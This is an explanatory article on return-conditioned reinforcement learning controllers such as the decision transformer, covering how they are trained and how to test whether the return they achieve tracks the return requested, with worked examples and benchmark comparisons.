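# Return-conditioned controllers: interpreting the return signal and testing whether behaviour follows it

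## How does a controller take a desired return as an instruction?

A return-conditioned controller is a program that chooses actions in an environment, such as a simulated robot or a video game, based partly on the total reward a user wants it to collect. It learns from recordings of earlier behaviour, in which each action is paired with the total reward that followed it. When the controller is used, a person supplies this number, hoping the controller will earn about that much.

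The best-known design is the decision transformer, which treats control as continuing a sequence, much as a language model continues a text (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021, *Decision Transformer*). The underlying idea appeared slightly earlier in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019), which trained agents to follow commands to obtain a certain amount of reward within a certain time. New variants are still appearing, such as *Decision Titan* (2026).

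### States, actions, rewards and returns

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from a numerical score. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The controller picks an action, such as a set of motor torques, and the environment produces a new state and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one run from a starting state until the robot falls over, the game finishes or time runs out. A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities over actions.

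The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The return-to-go at step $t$ is the part of that sum still to come:

$$\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T .$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. Many reinforcement learning methods shrink distant rewards by a discount factor, but the decision transformer uses the plain sum.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program tries actions and learns from the results. In the offline setting, it can learn only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. One or more other policies produced these episodes, which may be good, bad or mixed.

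The simplest use of such recordings is behaviour cloning. A network learns to output the recorded action from the recorded state, without the return as an input. If the recordings mix skilled and clumsy behaviour, the clone imitates the mixture.

The more traditional approach is to learn a critic, also called a Q-function. A critic takes a state and an action and estimates the return that will follow, so a program can choose the action with the highest estimate. Critics are awkward to train from fixed data. The usual training target is the observed reward plus the critic's own estimate for the next state, so errors in one estimate carry over into others. A policy that picks the highest-rated actions also tends to pick actions that the critic overrates. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the decision transformer avoids these problems because it never optimises against a learned estimate.

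### Labelling in hindsight

Recorded episodes contain states, actions and rewards, but no requested returns. Hindsight labelling supplies them by adding up the rewards that followed each action and treating the sum, called the return-to-go, as the return that was requested. This makes a poor episode that earned 1 a valid demonstration of how to earn 1, just as an episode that earned 8 demonstrates how to earn 8. Each step becomes one supervised example, with the state and return-to-go as input and the recorded action as the correct answer.

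Researchers used the same trick earlier with goals instead of returns. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes a trajectory that missed its goal as still being a successful example of how to reach the place where it ended up.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the attraction with a shortest-path problem. They generated 1,000 random walks of ten steps each on a graph of 20 nodes, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal node. A walk that stumbled on the goal after three moves is, in hindsight, a demonstration of how to obtain a return of −3. A transformer trained on these walks produced paths close to the shortest possible, though no expert had ever shown it one. (No user picked the number in this example. The network also predicted returns, and the experimenters weighted those predictions towards high values.)

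### The decision transformer step by step

The decision transformer represents an episode as one long sequence, with three entries for each time step:

$$\dots,\ \underbrace{\hat R_t,\ s_t,\ a_t}_{\text{step } t},\ \underbrace{\hat R_{t+1},\ s_{t+1},\ a_{t+1}}_{\text{step } t+1},\ \dots$$

The return-to-go and the state must come before the action that the network predicts. Three learned linear layers, one each for returns, states and actions, convert each entry into a fixed-length vector called a token. Images first go through a convolutional encoder. To mark the time step, the network adds the same vector to all three of that step's tokens. It takes in only the most recent $K$ steps, or at most $3K$ tokens.

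The tokens then pass through a GPT-type transformer, whose central operation is attention. The network computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. It compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A causal mask limits the comparison to the token itself and those before it, so predictions cannot draw on later states or actions. Only the return-to-go deliberately carries information about the future, because in training it summarises rewards that had not yet arrived.

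The network outputs a predicted action $\hat a_t$ at the position of each state token. For continuous actions such as torques, training minimises the average squared difference between $\hat a_t$ and the recorded action $a_t$. For discrete actions such as joystick moves, it uses cross-entropy, which penalises the network for giving the recorded action a low probability. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns but found no improvement, so the standard loss covers only actions.

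These are small networks by present standards. For the simulated robots, Chen and colleagues used three layers, one attention head, vectors of length 128 and a context of 20 steps. The history seems to matter in some settings. In the Atari game Breakout, cutting the context to a single step reduced the score from 267.5 to 73.9, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. They guess that past steps help the network identify which recorded policy it is imitating. If so, past steps, like the return-to-go, indicate how good the behaviour should be.

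In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that successive returns-to-go differ by one reward, so the whole series is equivalent to the latest return-to-go plus a list of the rewards already received. On the standard assumption that observations and actions contain everything in the history that is relevant to the decision, those past rewards are redundant, and only the latest return-to-go is informative about the future. Their version of the Decision Transformer removes the return tokens from the sequence and applies the latest return-to-go just before the action output.

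At run time there are no future rewards to add up, so the user supplies the first return-to-go. This is the request. The program then repeats a short loop:

1. Feed in the recent returns-to-go, states and actions, and read off the next action.
2. Carry out the action and observe the reward and the new state.
3. Subtract the reward from the current return-to-go, and append the result to the sequence together with the new state.

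The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes the desired return as a remaining budget. The comparison suits the arithmetic, but a budget usually limits spending, and here the user wants the controller to collect the whole amount.

### A five-step episode in numbers

An invented recording with rewards of 2, 0, 3, −1 and 4 has a return of 8. After the first reward of 2, 6 remains, and the third column of the table shows the remaining total at each step. The last two columns show a later run in which a user requested 10 from the same starting state.

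| Step | Recorded reward | Return-to-go as training label | Return-to-go as run-time input | Reward earned at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The recording supplies five training examples. For example, at step 3 the network learns to output the recorded action when the state is $s_3$ and the return-to-go is 6. A negative reward raises the return-to-go at the next step, so it goes from 3 to 4 between the last two steps.

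In the recording, subtracting the final reward leaves exactly zero because the labels are sums of those same rewards. In the run on the right, the return-to-go may not end at zero. The achieved return, which is the total reward the controller collected, is 7, and the return-to-go ends at 3. This remainder is always the request minus the achieved return, so the loop can subtract rewards correctly and still end with the request unmet.

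The columns also differ because a return-to-go of 10 at the starting state may lie outside the support of the data, meaning the range of returns that the recordings contain from that state. If it does, the network will still output an action, because it accepts any number as input, but it was trained on no example of that return from that state.

### Upside-down reinforcement learning and RvS

In upside-down reinforcement learning, the command consists of a desired return and a desired horizon, which is the number of steps in which to obtain that return. The method is called "upside-down" because the "behaviour function" of Srivastava and colleagues takes a return as input and produces probabilities over actions, whereas a critic takes an action as input and predicts a return.

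Their toy example shows why the horizon is useful. From a state $s_0$, action $a_1$ gives a reward of 2 and leads to a state where the only further move gives −1. Action $a_2$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Both actions can therefore produce a return of 1, $a_2$ in one step and $a_1$ in two, so the controller needs the horizon to choose between them. With a table of past episodes, one could choose by counting how often each action came first among the recorded segments that start in this state and have the requested length and return. A neural network replaces the table because most combinations of state, return and horizon never occur in the data.

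The run-time loop is the same as before, except that it also reduces the horizon by one at each step. During evaluation, Srivastava and colleagues keep the horizon at one or more. They also cap the desired return at an estimate of the highest return the environment allows, since negative rewards could otherwise raise it beyond what is achievable.

Unlike the decision transformer, their agent gathers its own data. It starts with random behaviour and keeps its best episodes. It then commands itself to achieve returns between the average of those episodes and one standard deviation above it, and trains on the resulting episodes. They found that joining the command to the state gave very inconsistent results. Multiplying the network's internal signals by the command was more reliable, and this design tends to make the network's output depend more strongly on the command.

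Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, went the other way and asked how little machinery would do. RvS stands for reinforcement learning via supervised learning. Their network has two hidden layers of 1,024 units, no attention and no history. It takes the current state joined to a single number, the average reward per step over the rest of the episode:

$$\omega_t = \frac{1}{H-t+1}\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} .$$

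$H$ is the maximum episode length, even for episodes that end early. In the recording above, with $H=5$, the label at step 1 is $8/5 = 1.6$ and at step 3 it is $6/3 = 2$. Had the robot fallen after the third step, the label at step 1 would be $5/5 = 1$, where dividing by the three steps actually taken would have given about 1.67. The fixed denominator stops a short burst of reward before a fall from looking like good performance. (A second version of RvS takes a goal state in place of the reward.)

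### The D4RL tasks and score

Most of the published measurements on these controllers use D4RL, a public collection of recorded control data. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) assembled it so that researchers could compare offline methods on the same recordings and then test the resulting controllers in a simulator. Three of its simulated robots appear often: hopper, a one-legged hopping machine; walker2d, which has two legs; and halfcheetah, a two-legged runner. All three earn reward mainly for moving forward. Each has several datasets, which differ in what controlled the robot during recording.

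| Dataset | Where the recordings come from | Steps in the original release |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | One policy whose training stopped part-way | 1,000,000 |
| Medium-replay | Everything the learner did on its way to the medium level | 200,920 (hopper), 100,930 (walker2d), 101,000 (halfcheetah) |
| Medium-expert | Equal parts from a medium policy and an expert | 2,000,000 |

According to Chen and colleagues, the medium policy scores about a third as high as the expert. For a return-conditioned controller, the spread of returns in a dataset matters as much as their level. The medium-replay dataset covers a learner's progress from an incompetent start, so it contains many different returns. The medium dataset comes from a single policy. The medium-expert dataset has two clusters of returns, which Emmons and colleagues show clearly for walker2d.

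Raw returns are hard to compare between robots, so papers usually give a D4RL score:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}} .$$

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and the expert scores 100. The expert is a policy trained with soft actor-critic, a standard method that uses a critic. The expert's average returns are about 3,234 on hopper, 4,592 on walker2d and 12,135 on halfcheetah.

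For their main results, Chen and colleagues requested 3,600 on hopper and 5,000 on walker2d, both around a tenth more than the expert's average. On halfcheetah they requested 6,000, about half the expert's return, because the recordings there are weaker. For two of their Atari games they requested roughly five times the best return in the data. Setting the request high remains common practice. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes the first return-to-go as generally higher than the theoretical maximum, so as to draw out high-scoring behaviour. Researchers who set the number this way are asking for the best available performance and don't expect to receive the amount they request.

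Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a controller follows its request. Emmons and colleagues include a baseline that clones only the top tenth of the recorded episodes and takes no return as input. Averaged over twelve locomotion datasets, this baseline scores 56.2, close to the decision transformer's 57.0 and reward-conditioned RvS's 54.7, while cloning every episode scores 39.6. In a test separate from the benchmark, Chen and colleagues varied the requested return and reported that it correlated highly with the achieved return.

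### What the training loss checks

For all their differences, these methods share one objective. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write it in a general form. With the return-to-go as the label, it is

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{\text{episodes}}\ \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \hat R_t),$$

where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, \hat R_t)$ is the probability that the controller gives to the recorded action. For continuous actions, the squared error plays the same part. The rule for choosing the return at run time is a separate ingredient, which the user adds after training has finished.

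Every term in the loss compares a predicted action with a recorded one. Training never runs the controller to see what return it obtains, so a network can do well on this loss and still perform poorly in use. A small error in an early action can lead to states that the recordings hardly cover, where further errors follow. On a simulated kitchen task, Emmons and colleagues found that training settings with nearly identical error on held-out data differed by a factor of up to 1.4 in the return they achieved.

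Collecting new data does not by itself close the gap. Suppose the run in the table, which had a request of 10 and earned 7, is added to the training set, as in upside-down reinforcement learning. Hindsight labelling marks it as an example of how to earn 7. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* identifies the same limitation in methods that use goals, where the mismatch between the original goal and the outcome never counts as evidence against the actions. The loss fits the actions that accompanied a return but does not measure whether the controller will obtain that return when it is requested.

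## What would make the return signal interpretable?

The training loss does not measure whether the controller achieves the return it is given, so the label "desired return" is no evidence of what that input does. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised researchers for naming parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" and then treating the name as if it proved something. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his remedy, which was to rename the part "G0034" and see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. If the return input were renamed G0034, only the controller's behaviour could persuade someone that an 8 in that position means "collect 8".

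### A readable model and a meaningful input

In machine learning, "interpretable" usually describes a model whose workings a person can understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that even this meaning covers several ideas. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.

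Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, looked for a way to measure simulatability without human volunteers. They trained roughly 40,000 small policies to imitate expert networks, then rewrote the policies as plain step-by-step code. They used the time the code takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one action by hand, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. These policies take only the state as input, so the measurements concern how easily a person can follow the path from state to action.

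For a request, "interpretable" means that a single input affects behaviour in the way its name suggests. Decomposability comes closest to this sense. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured it with a survey that asked people how a formula behaves when one of its variables varies within an interval. A reader could answer the same question about a simple controller, for example that raising the return input from 5 to 10 changes the action from "rest" to "work". But the input's name refers to a return, and the controller outputs only an action. The return also depends on how the environment responds over a whole episode, which a reader can't determine from the controller alone.

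An example in Lipton's paper shows how a correct reading can still mislead. A model for predicting death from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. The association was real, because these patients received more aggressive treatment, but using the model to decide who needs treatment would have been a mistake. Return-conditioned controllers involve a similar change of use, because the number records what followed an action in training, but at run time the user treats it as an instruction to produce that result.

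### Five claims about the request

Let $z$ be the request, and $\pi_z$ the controller when it runs with that request, including the loop that subtracts rewards. The expected return under the request is

$$J(z) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_z}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\right],$$

where the average covers different starting states and any randomness in the controller or the environment. "The controller follows the request" could mean at least five things, which form a rough ladder. Each applies to some stated range of requests, since a controller may do well on one range and badly on another.

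The weakest claim is sensitivity, meaning that changing the request changes the actions at all. For some history $h$ and some pair of requests,

$$\pi(\cdot \mid h, z) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid h, z').$$

To test whether behaviour follows the return signal, a researcher gives the network the same history twice with different returns-to-go and compares the outputs. This doesn't require a simulator. A decision transformer has several returns-to-go in its context, so the researcher has to change them together. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) defines this change as adding the same amount to each one.

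Ordering means that a higher request gives a higher expected return:

$$z < z' \;\Rightarrow\; J(z) < J(z').$$

Testing this requires running the controller, usually for many episodes for each requested return. The inequality must be strict because a constant controller would pass if equal returns counted.

Calibration requires the amounts to match:

$$J(z) = z.$$

Exact calibration implies ordering, and ordering implies sensitivity, because the expected return cannot change unless some action changes. But real tests allow a margin of error, and if that margin is 50 points, requests less than 100 points apart can still come out in the wrong order. Earning more than requested also counts as a failure of calibration. The main theorem of Brandfonbrener and colleagues puts an upper limit on the request minus the expected return, so it limits shortfalls but not excesses.

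Even a calibrated controller may behave in a way the user did not want, because many different episodes have the same return. The fourth claim is that the request produces the intended kind of behaviour. To make this testable, someone has to name a feature $\varphi$ of an episode $\tau$, such as average speed or number of falls, and a set $\Phi_z$ of acceptable values for each request. The test is then

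$$P_{\pi_z}\big(\varphi(\tau) \in \Phi_z\big) \geq 1-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the failure rate the user will tolerate. The choice of feature and range has to come before the runs. Almost any pattern can look intended afterwards.

The last claim is that researchers have identified an internal cause, a component $c$ of the network that carries the request to the action. The usual test is patching. The researcher runs the network with request $z$, but replaces the component's value with the one it takes under $z'$. If the component carries the request, the actions should become those for $z'$:

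$$\pi\big(\cdot \mid h, z;\ c \leftarrow c(h,z')\big) \approx \pi(\cdot \mid h, z').$$

The component has to be narrower than the return input itself, which trivially causes any variation in the actions with the number. Finding an internal cause also does not establish the other claims. A researcher could find exactly which component makes the actions vary with the number in a controller that fails ordering. That would explain the variation but would not make the number more useful as a request.

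### Controllers that pass one claim and fail the next

In an invented task that illustrates the differences, an episode has ten steps. At each step the controller either works, earning 1, or rests, earning 0, so returns range from 0 to 10. Suppose the user wants the work spread evenly over the episode, and every controller acts on the original request $z$.

| Controller | $J(2)$ | $J(5)$ | $J(10)$ | First claim it fails |
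|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always works | 10 | 10 | 10 | Sensitivity |
| Works on odd steps if $z$ is odd, and on even steps if $z$ is even | 5 | 5 | 5 | Ordering |
| Works for five steps, then at each later step with probability $z/10$ | 6 | 7.5 | 10 | Calibration |
| Works throughout with probability $z/10$, otherwise rests throughout | 2 | 5 | 10 | Intended behaviour |
| Spaces $z$ working steps evenly, using three internal copies of $z$ and a majority vote | 2 | 5 | 10 | Identified internal cause |

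The odd–even controller's actions are as sensitive to the request as they can be. Changing the request from 4 to 5 reverses all ten actions, but the return stays at 5.

The next controller in the table earns 6 when the user requests 2. Its expected return still rises linearly with the request, so the correlation between the two is exactly 1. The high correlation that Chen and colleagues reported for the decision transformer is therefore evidence for ordering, but testing calibration requires comparing the requested returns with the returns earned.

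The all-or-nothing controller has perfect calibration, but every episode earns either 0 or 10, so a user who requests 5 will never get 5. Calibration as defined here concerns the average, so anyone testing it should also report how much returns vary between episodes.

The final controller does everything the user wanted. It holds three copies of the request and follows the majority, so its actions stay the same if a researcher removes or patches one copy. Testing one component at a time would wrongly suggest that none of them matters. A researcher who patched two copies together would find that they do affect the actions.

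### Surface numerical dependence

A controller shows surface numerical dependence when its actions vary with the number in the return input, but the number does not mean "obtain this much". Such a controller passes the sensitivity test but fails the calibration test.

Both the odd–even controller and the one that earns 6 for a request of 2 fit this description, but the odd–even controller is worse because every request earns 5. The other controller's returns don't match the requests, but a user who measured $J$ at a few requests could work out that earning 7 takes a request of 4. The scale then comes from the user's measurements, which the user has to repeat whenever the environment changes.

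Yang and Zhang took a controller trained on halfcheetah and used it, without further training, on a task where the robot must hold a target speed. The reward includes a penalty for motor effort, which depends on how the robot moves, so they could not calculate the right request from the speed alone. They tried 40 candidate requests to find the best ones for the slowest and fastest targets, then interpolated linearly between those two for the other targets. Their controller got an average return of −142.3, against −764.6 for a decision transformer with requests chosen the same way. With only five candidates, their controller averaged −158.5.

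The straight line's success is good evidence that speed changed fairly smoothly with the request, because the line would have worked poorly otherwise. It is not evidence that the controller was calibrated on the new task, which would have been a lot to expect, since that task scores the robot differently and ends after 200 steps, while training episodes lasted 1,000.

### A plain number or an index to a family of policies

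Yang and Zhang describe the problem with existing controllers as treating returns-to-go as "simple numerical inputs". Ideally, they argue, a decision transformer represents a family of policies with the request as its index:

$$\Pi = \{\pi_z \mid z \in \mathbb{R}_+\}.$$

Taken literally, the formula is satisfied by any controller, because fixing $z$ gives a policy. The odd–even controller therefore defines a family of this kind, and so does the constant controller, although every index in its family gives the same policy. Yang and Zhang want a family ordered by performance, in which a higher index gives a policy with a higher expected return. Ideally, the index also equals that return. Their contrast between a number and an index is therefore about ordering and calibration.

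They express the ordering part as a condition on a critic $Q$:

$$\frac{\partial\, Q\big(s, \pi(s, z)\big)}{\partial z} \geq 0.$$

In any state, the critic's rating of the chosen action must not fall as the request rises. Yang and Zhang's method, Q-ALIGN DT, penalises violations during training. As a definition of ordering, this condition is weaker than $J(z) < J(z')$, because a constant controller satisfies it: its rating never changes with the request. The condition also concerns estimates for single actions, and the critic may be wrong about what happens over a whole episode. They therefore also run the controller over a range of requests and measure how far the achieved returns are from the requested ones.

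In the same kind of test, they found that earlier controllers showed "almost no sensitivity" to the request on halfcheetah. They based this on achieved returns, which barely changed as the request rose. In the terms used here, that is a failure of ordering. The actions may still have changed, since the odd–even controller would produce the same flat curve. To find out whether the request affects a network's actions, one has to compare those actions on identical histories under different requests. If the request has no effect, the network may need a different repair than if it changes the actions in an unhelpful way.

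### Replacing the neural network with trees

If unreadable networks are part of the difficulty, one response is to use a more readable model. Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control*. They kept the training procedure and replaced the network with five other kinds of model. In upside-down reinforcement learning, the command is a desired return and a horizon.

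Four of the five combine simpler models, usually decision trees. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of threshold tests, such as whether the pole's angle is above some value. A random forest averages many trees, each built with some random choices, and extremely randomised trees use more randomness. AdaBoost and XGBoost add models one at a time, each trained to reduce the errors of those before it. The fifth, k-nearest neighbours, finds the most similar examples in the data and copies their actions.

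The three tasks are small, standard control problems:

- In CartPole, the controller balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 for every step, up to 200.
- In Acrobot, it swings a two-link arm up to a target and loses 1 for every step until it gets there.
- In Lunar Lander, it earns 100 for landing a spacecraft and loses 100 for crashing, with smaller rewards and costs along the way.

Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues trained each model for 500 episodes with each of five random seeds, then tested it over 100 queries. The table gives the return they requested, then the average return the model achieved.

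| Model | CartPole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 200 → 199.9 | −63 → −75.0 | 49 → −157.0 |
| Random forest | 200 → 188.3 | −79 → −100.1 | 57 → −54.7 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 200 → 181.6 | −75 → −100.0 | 34 → −127.8 |
| AdaBoost | 200 → 168.6 | −77 → −109.0 | 45 → −108.3 |
| XGBoost | 200 → 199.3 | −114 → −100.0 | 136 → −77.0 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 200 → 85.1 | −129 → −160.5 | 62 → −128.5 |

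The scores give mixed support to the paper's conclusion that tree-based models can perform as well as neural networks. The network did best on CartPole and Acrobot, and worst on Lunar Lander. The random forest's lead there is uncertain, since its average of −54.7 has a standard deviation of 96.2.

The results give very limited evidence about the command, because each model received only one command per task. On CartPole, the command was always a return of 200 in 200 steps. For the other two tasks, the experimenters used the most common command from the last 100 training episodes. One command gives a single point on the curve $J(z)$, which cannot show ordering. Comparing models doesn't help either, since a difference between XGBoost and a random forest may not come from their different commands.

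On CartPole, the achieved return closely matched the request of 200, but 200 is also the highest possible return, so a controller that ignored the request and always balanced the pole would have matched it just as well. A request for 50 would have been more informative, because a controller able to balance the pole would have had to end the episode early to meet it. On Lunar Lander, where the requests were not at a known maximum, every model was given a positive target return but averaged a negative one. The gaps ranged from about 112 points for the random forest to 213 for XGBoost.

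### What the importance scores reveal about the command

The case for better interpretability rests on feature importance, a score for how much each input contributes to a tree's decisions. A group of training examples is "impure" if it mixes different recorded actions. Each question in a tree splits a group into purer ones, and an input's importance reflects how much the questions about that input reduce impurity. Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues calculated these scores for three states in each task.

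For the random forest on CartPole, the pole's angular velocity was the most important input in all three states. The cart's position mattered mainly at the start of the episode. On Acrobot, extremely randomised trees relied most on the angular velocities of the two links. On Lunar Lander, the spacecraft's height dominated for the random forest, and the leg-contact sensors scored very low. These results are plausible, but they describe only individual moments. In a two-page version of the study, which shows a single CartPole state, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues name the pole's angle as the most important input instead.

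The charts also show importances for the command (the desired return and the horizon). The written analysis covers only the state features, although how much the forests used the command would have been the more unusual finding.

Even a high importance score for the desired return would not have shown whether requesting a larger return leads to more reward or less, because importance scores have no direction. They measure how well an input separates the recorded actions, which is at most a hint of sensitivity to that input. In CartPole, every step earns exactly 1, so the remaining return and the remaining number of steps are practically the same number throughout training and testing. A forest can split on either one, so the way importance divides between them is largely arbitrary.

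A readable model could still make some of the claims easier to check. In a single decision tree, a reader could list every split on the desired return and see which actions lie on either side. This would show whether the actions are sensitive to the desired return without running the model. It would also identify the internal cause, because the desired return can affect the action only through those splits. In a forest, the reader would have to do this for many trees at once. Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues acknowledge that forests are less interpretable than single trees, and Lipton points out that a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

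Reading the model is not enough to establish ordering or calibration. The thresholds in a tree determine which way to push the cart, but how long the pole then stays up depends on the physics of the cart and pole. To find $J(z)$, someone has to run the controller or have a description of the environment simple enough to calculate with. A readable model can also have a useless request, as the one-line odd–even controller does, while a network too large for anyone to read could have $J(z) = z$ over its whole range.

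## Do decision transformers deliver the return they are asked for?

Ordering and calibration are claims about the curve $J(z)$, the expected return under each request. A sweep test measures this curve directly. The experimenter picks a list of requests, runs the controller for several episodes at each one, and plots the average achieved return against the requested return. If the controller is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, where the achieved and requested returns are equal. A constant controller, which behaves the same whatever the user requests, gives a horizontal line.

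The experimenter has to choose the range of requested returns, the gaps between them and the number of episodes for each. Training the same network twice gives somewhat different controllers, so most researchers repeat the sweep over several training runs with different random seeds.

### Four measures of tracking

A plot is easy to read but hard to compare across dozens of controllers, so researchers reduce it to a number. Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the requests, $y_j$ the average achieved return for request $z_j$, and $\bar z$ and $\bar y$ the averages of the two lists. The correlation is

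$$r = \frac{\sum_j (z_j-\bar z)(y_j-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (z_j-\bar z)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (y_j-\bar y)^2}} .$$

It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whichever line that is. The slope of the best-fitting line is

$$b = \frac{\sum_j (z_j-\bar z)(y_j-\bar y)}{\sum_j (z_j-\bar z)^2} ,$$

which is how much the achieved return rises, on average, when the request rises by 1. The other two measures compare the achieved return with the request itself. They are the mean absolute error and the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

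$$\text{MAE} = \frac1n\sum_j |y_j - z_j| , \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_j (y_j - z_j)^2} .$$

Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so the RMSE is never smaller than the mean absolute error.

Three hypothetical controllers show how much the choice matters. The first barely responds to the requested return, the second always earns 10 more than requested, and the third earns 50 whatever the request.

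| Request | Barely responds | Always 10 too high | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 10 | 50 |
| 25 | 47.5 | 35 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| 75 | 52.5 | 85 | 50 |
| 100 | 55 | 110 | 50 |
| **Correlation** | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| **Slope** | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Mean absolute error** | 27 | 10 | 30 |
| **RMSE** | 31.8 | 10 | 35.4 |

The first two controllers both have a perfect correlation. But a user who asks the first one for 0 gets 45, and a user who asks it for 100 gets 55. Its RMSE of 31.8 is much closer to the constant controller's than to the second controller's. (The constant controller has no correlation because the formula divides zero by zero.)

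The RMSE doesn't show what kind of mistake a controller makes. Its square splits into parts that do:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = (\bar y - \bar z)^2 + (1-b)^2\, s_z^2 + \frac1n\sum_j e_j^2 .$$

Here $s_z^2$ is the variance of the requests, which is 1,250 in the example, and $e_j$ is the distance of point $j$ from the best-fitting line. For the controller that is always 10 too high, only the first part of the error is nonzero, and it equals $10^2 = 100$. For the one that barely responds, only the middle part is nonzero, and it equals $0.9^2 \times 1{,}250 = 1{,}012.5$, whose square root is 31.8. The user can correct the first controller's error by asking for 10 less. To get 0 from the second, the user would have to ask for −450, and this would work only if the line continued that far.

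Real controllers can also show a high correlation between requested and achieved returns while missing some requests by a wide margin. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, give an example from a maze in which reward depends on closeness to a goal. Their controller, which uses a critic to choose among candidate actions, earned 37.80, 46.85 and 80.16 when asked for 10, 40 and 80. These figures give a correlation of 0.97, a slope of 0.62 and an RMSE of 16.5, although the controller earned nearly four times the lowest return requested. Pei and colleagues use the three runs only to illustrate that higher requests bring the agent closer to the goal, and the results support that.

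The measured error also depends on the order of averaging. An experimenter can average the returns over all episodes for a request and compare that average with the request, as in the formulas above, or take the absolute error of each episode and average those errors. When the request is 5, the all-or-nothing controller of the previous section earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, so its error is 0 by the first method and 5 by the second. The second method therefore also penalises a controller for varying between episodes.

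### The 2021 sweep

When Chen and colleagues introduced the decision transformer, they tested it with a range of requested returns on Atari games and D4RL medium-replay datasets. Requested and observed returns were "highly correlated" on every task, and they matched almost perfectly on Pong, halfcheetah and walker2d. On Seaquest, a submarine game, requesting more than the best return in the data could still increase the observed return, so they concluded that the decision transformer can sometimes extrapolate.

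On this evidence, the requested return appeared to control how well the policy performed. Chen and colleagues described choosing the desired return as a way to specify how expert the policy should be.

The paper gives no error figures for the sweep, but its benchmark results provide one more pair of requested and achieved returns for each task. For the Atari games, behaviour cloning with the same network design is also a useful control.

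| Game | Request | Request relative to best return in data | Decision transformer earned | Cloning with no request earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 90 | about equal | 76.9 | 40.9 |
| Pong | 20 | about equal | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| Qbert | 2,500 | about 5 times | 2,215.8 | 2,464.1 |
| Seaquest | 1,450 | about 5 times | 1,129.3 | 968.6 |

The last column is needed to judge whether the return input mattered, because without it the scores in all four games look like fair matches for the requested returns. The input seems to have made a large difference on Breakout and Pong. On Qbert, however, cloning came closer to the requested 2,500 without being given a target return.

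If the 1,450 requested on Seaquest is about five times the best return in the data, that best return was about 290. The cloning network, which receives no request, earned 969, more than three times as much. Beating the best recorded return is therefore not evidence that the controller acted on a high request. The decision transformer earned 1,129, but its lead of 160 is small given the reported spreads over three training runs, 189 for the decision transformer and 134 for the cloning network. The benchmark gives little support to the extrapolation result. That result might still hold, since the sweep varied the request and the benchmark did not.

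On the robot tasks, the decision transformer's medium-replay D4RL scores convert to returns of about 4,260 on halfcheetah, 3,060 on walker2d and 2,670 on hopper, which is 26 to 39 per cent less than the returns requested in the benchmark. So the near-exact matches between requested and achieved returns on halfcheetah and walker2d presumably occurred at lower requested returns.

### The 2026 comparison

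Yang and Zhang ran a much finer sweep to test their own method, Q-ALIGN DT, against five others, which they retrained with the original code. They raised the requested return in steps of 100 and ran 30 episodes at each value. They averaged the D4RL score over those episodes, calculated the RMSE over all requests, and repeated this for five seeds.

The earlier methods were the decision transformer (DT); Decision ConvFormer (DC), which replaces attention with convolution; RADT, which feeds returns into the network through a separate pathway; and QT and QCS, which train the policy partly to choose actions to which a critic assigns high values. Q-ALIGN DT also uses a critic, but to enforce ordering. The table gives RMSE in D4RL points, so lower is better.

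| Dataset | DT | DC | RADT | QT | QCS | Q-ALIGN DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker2d medium-replay | 18.7 | 14.1 | 14.3 | 35.9 | 20.6 | 6.4 |
| hopper medium-replay | 11.4 | 12.7 | 6.5 | 39.7 | 27.5 | 10.1 |
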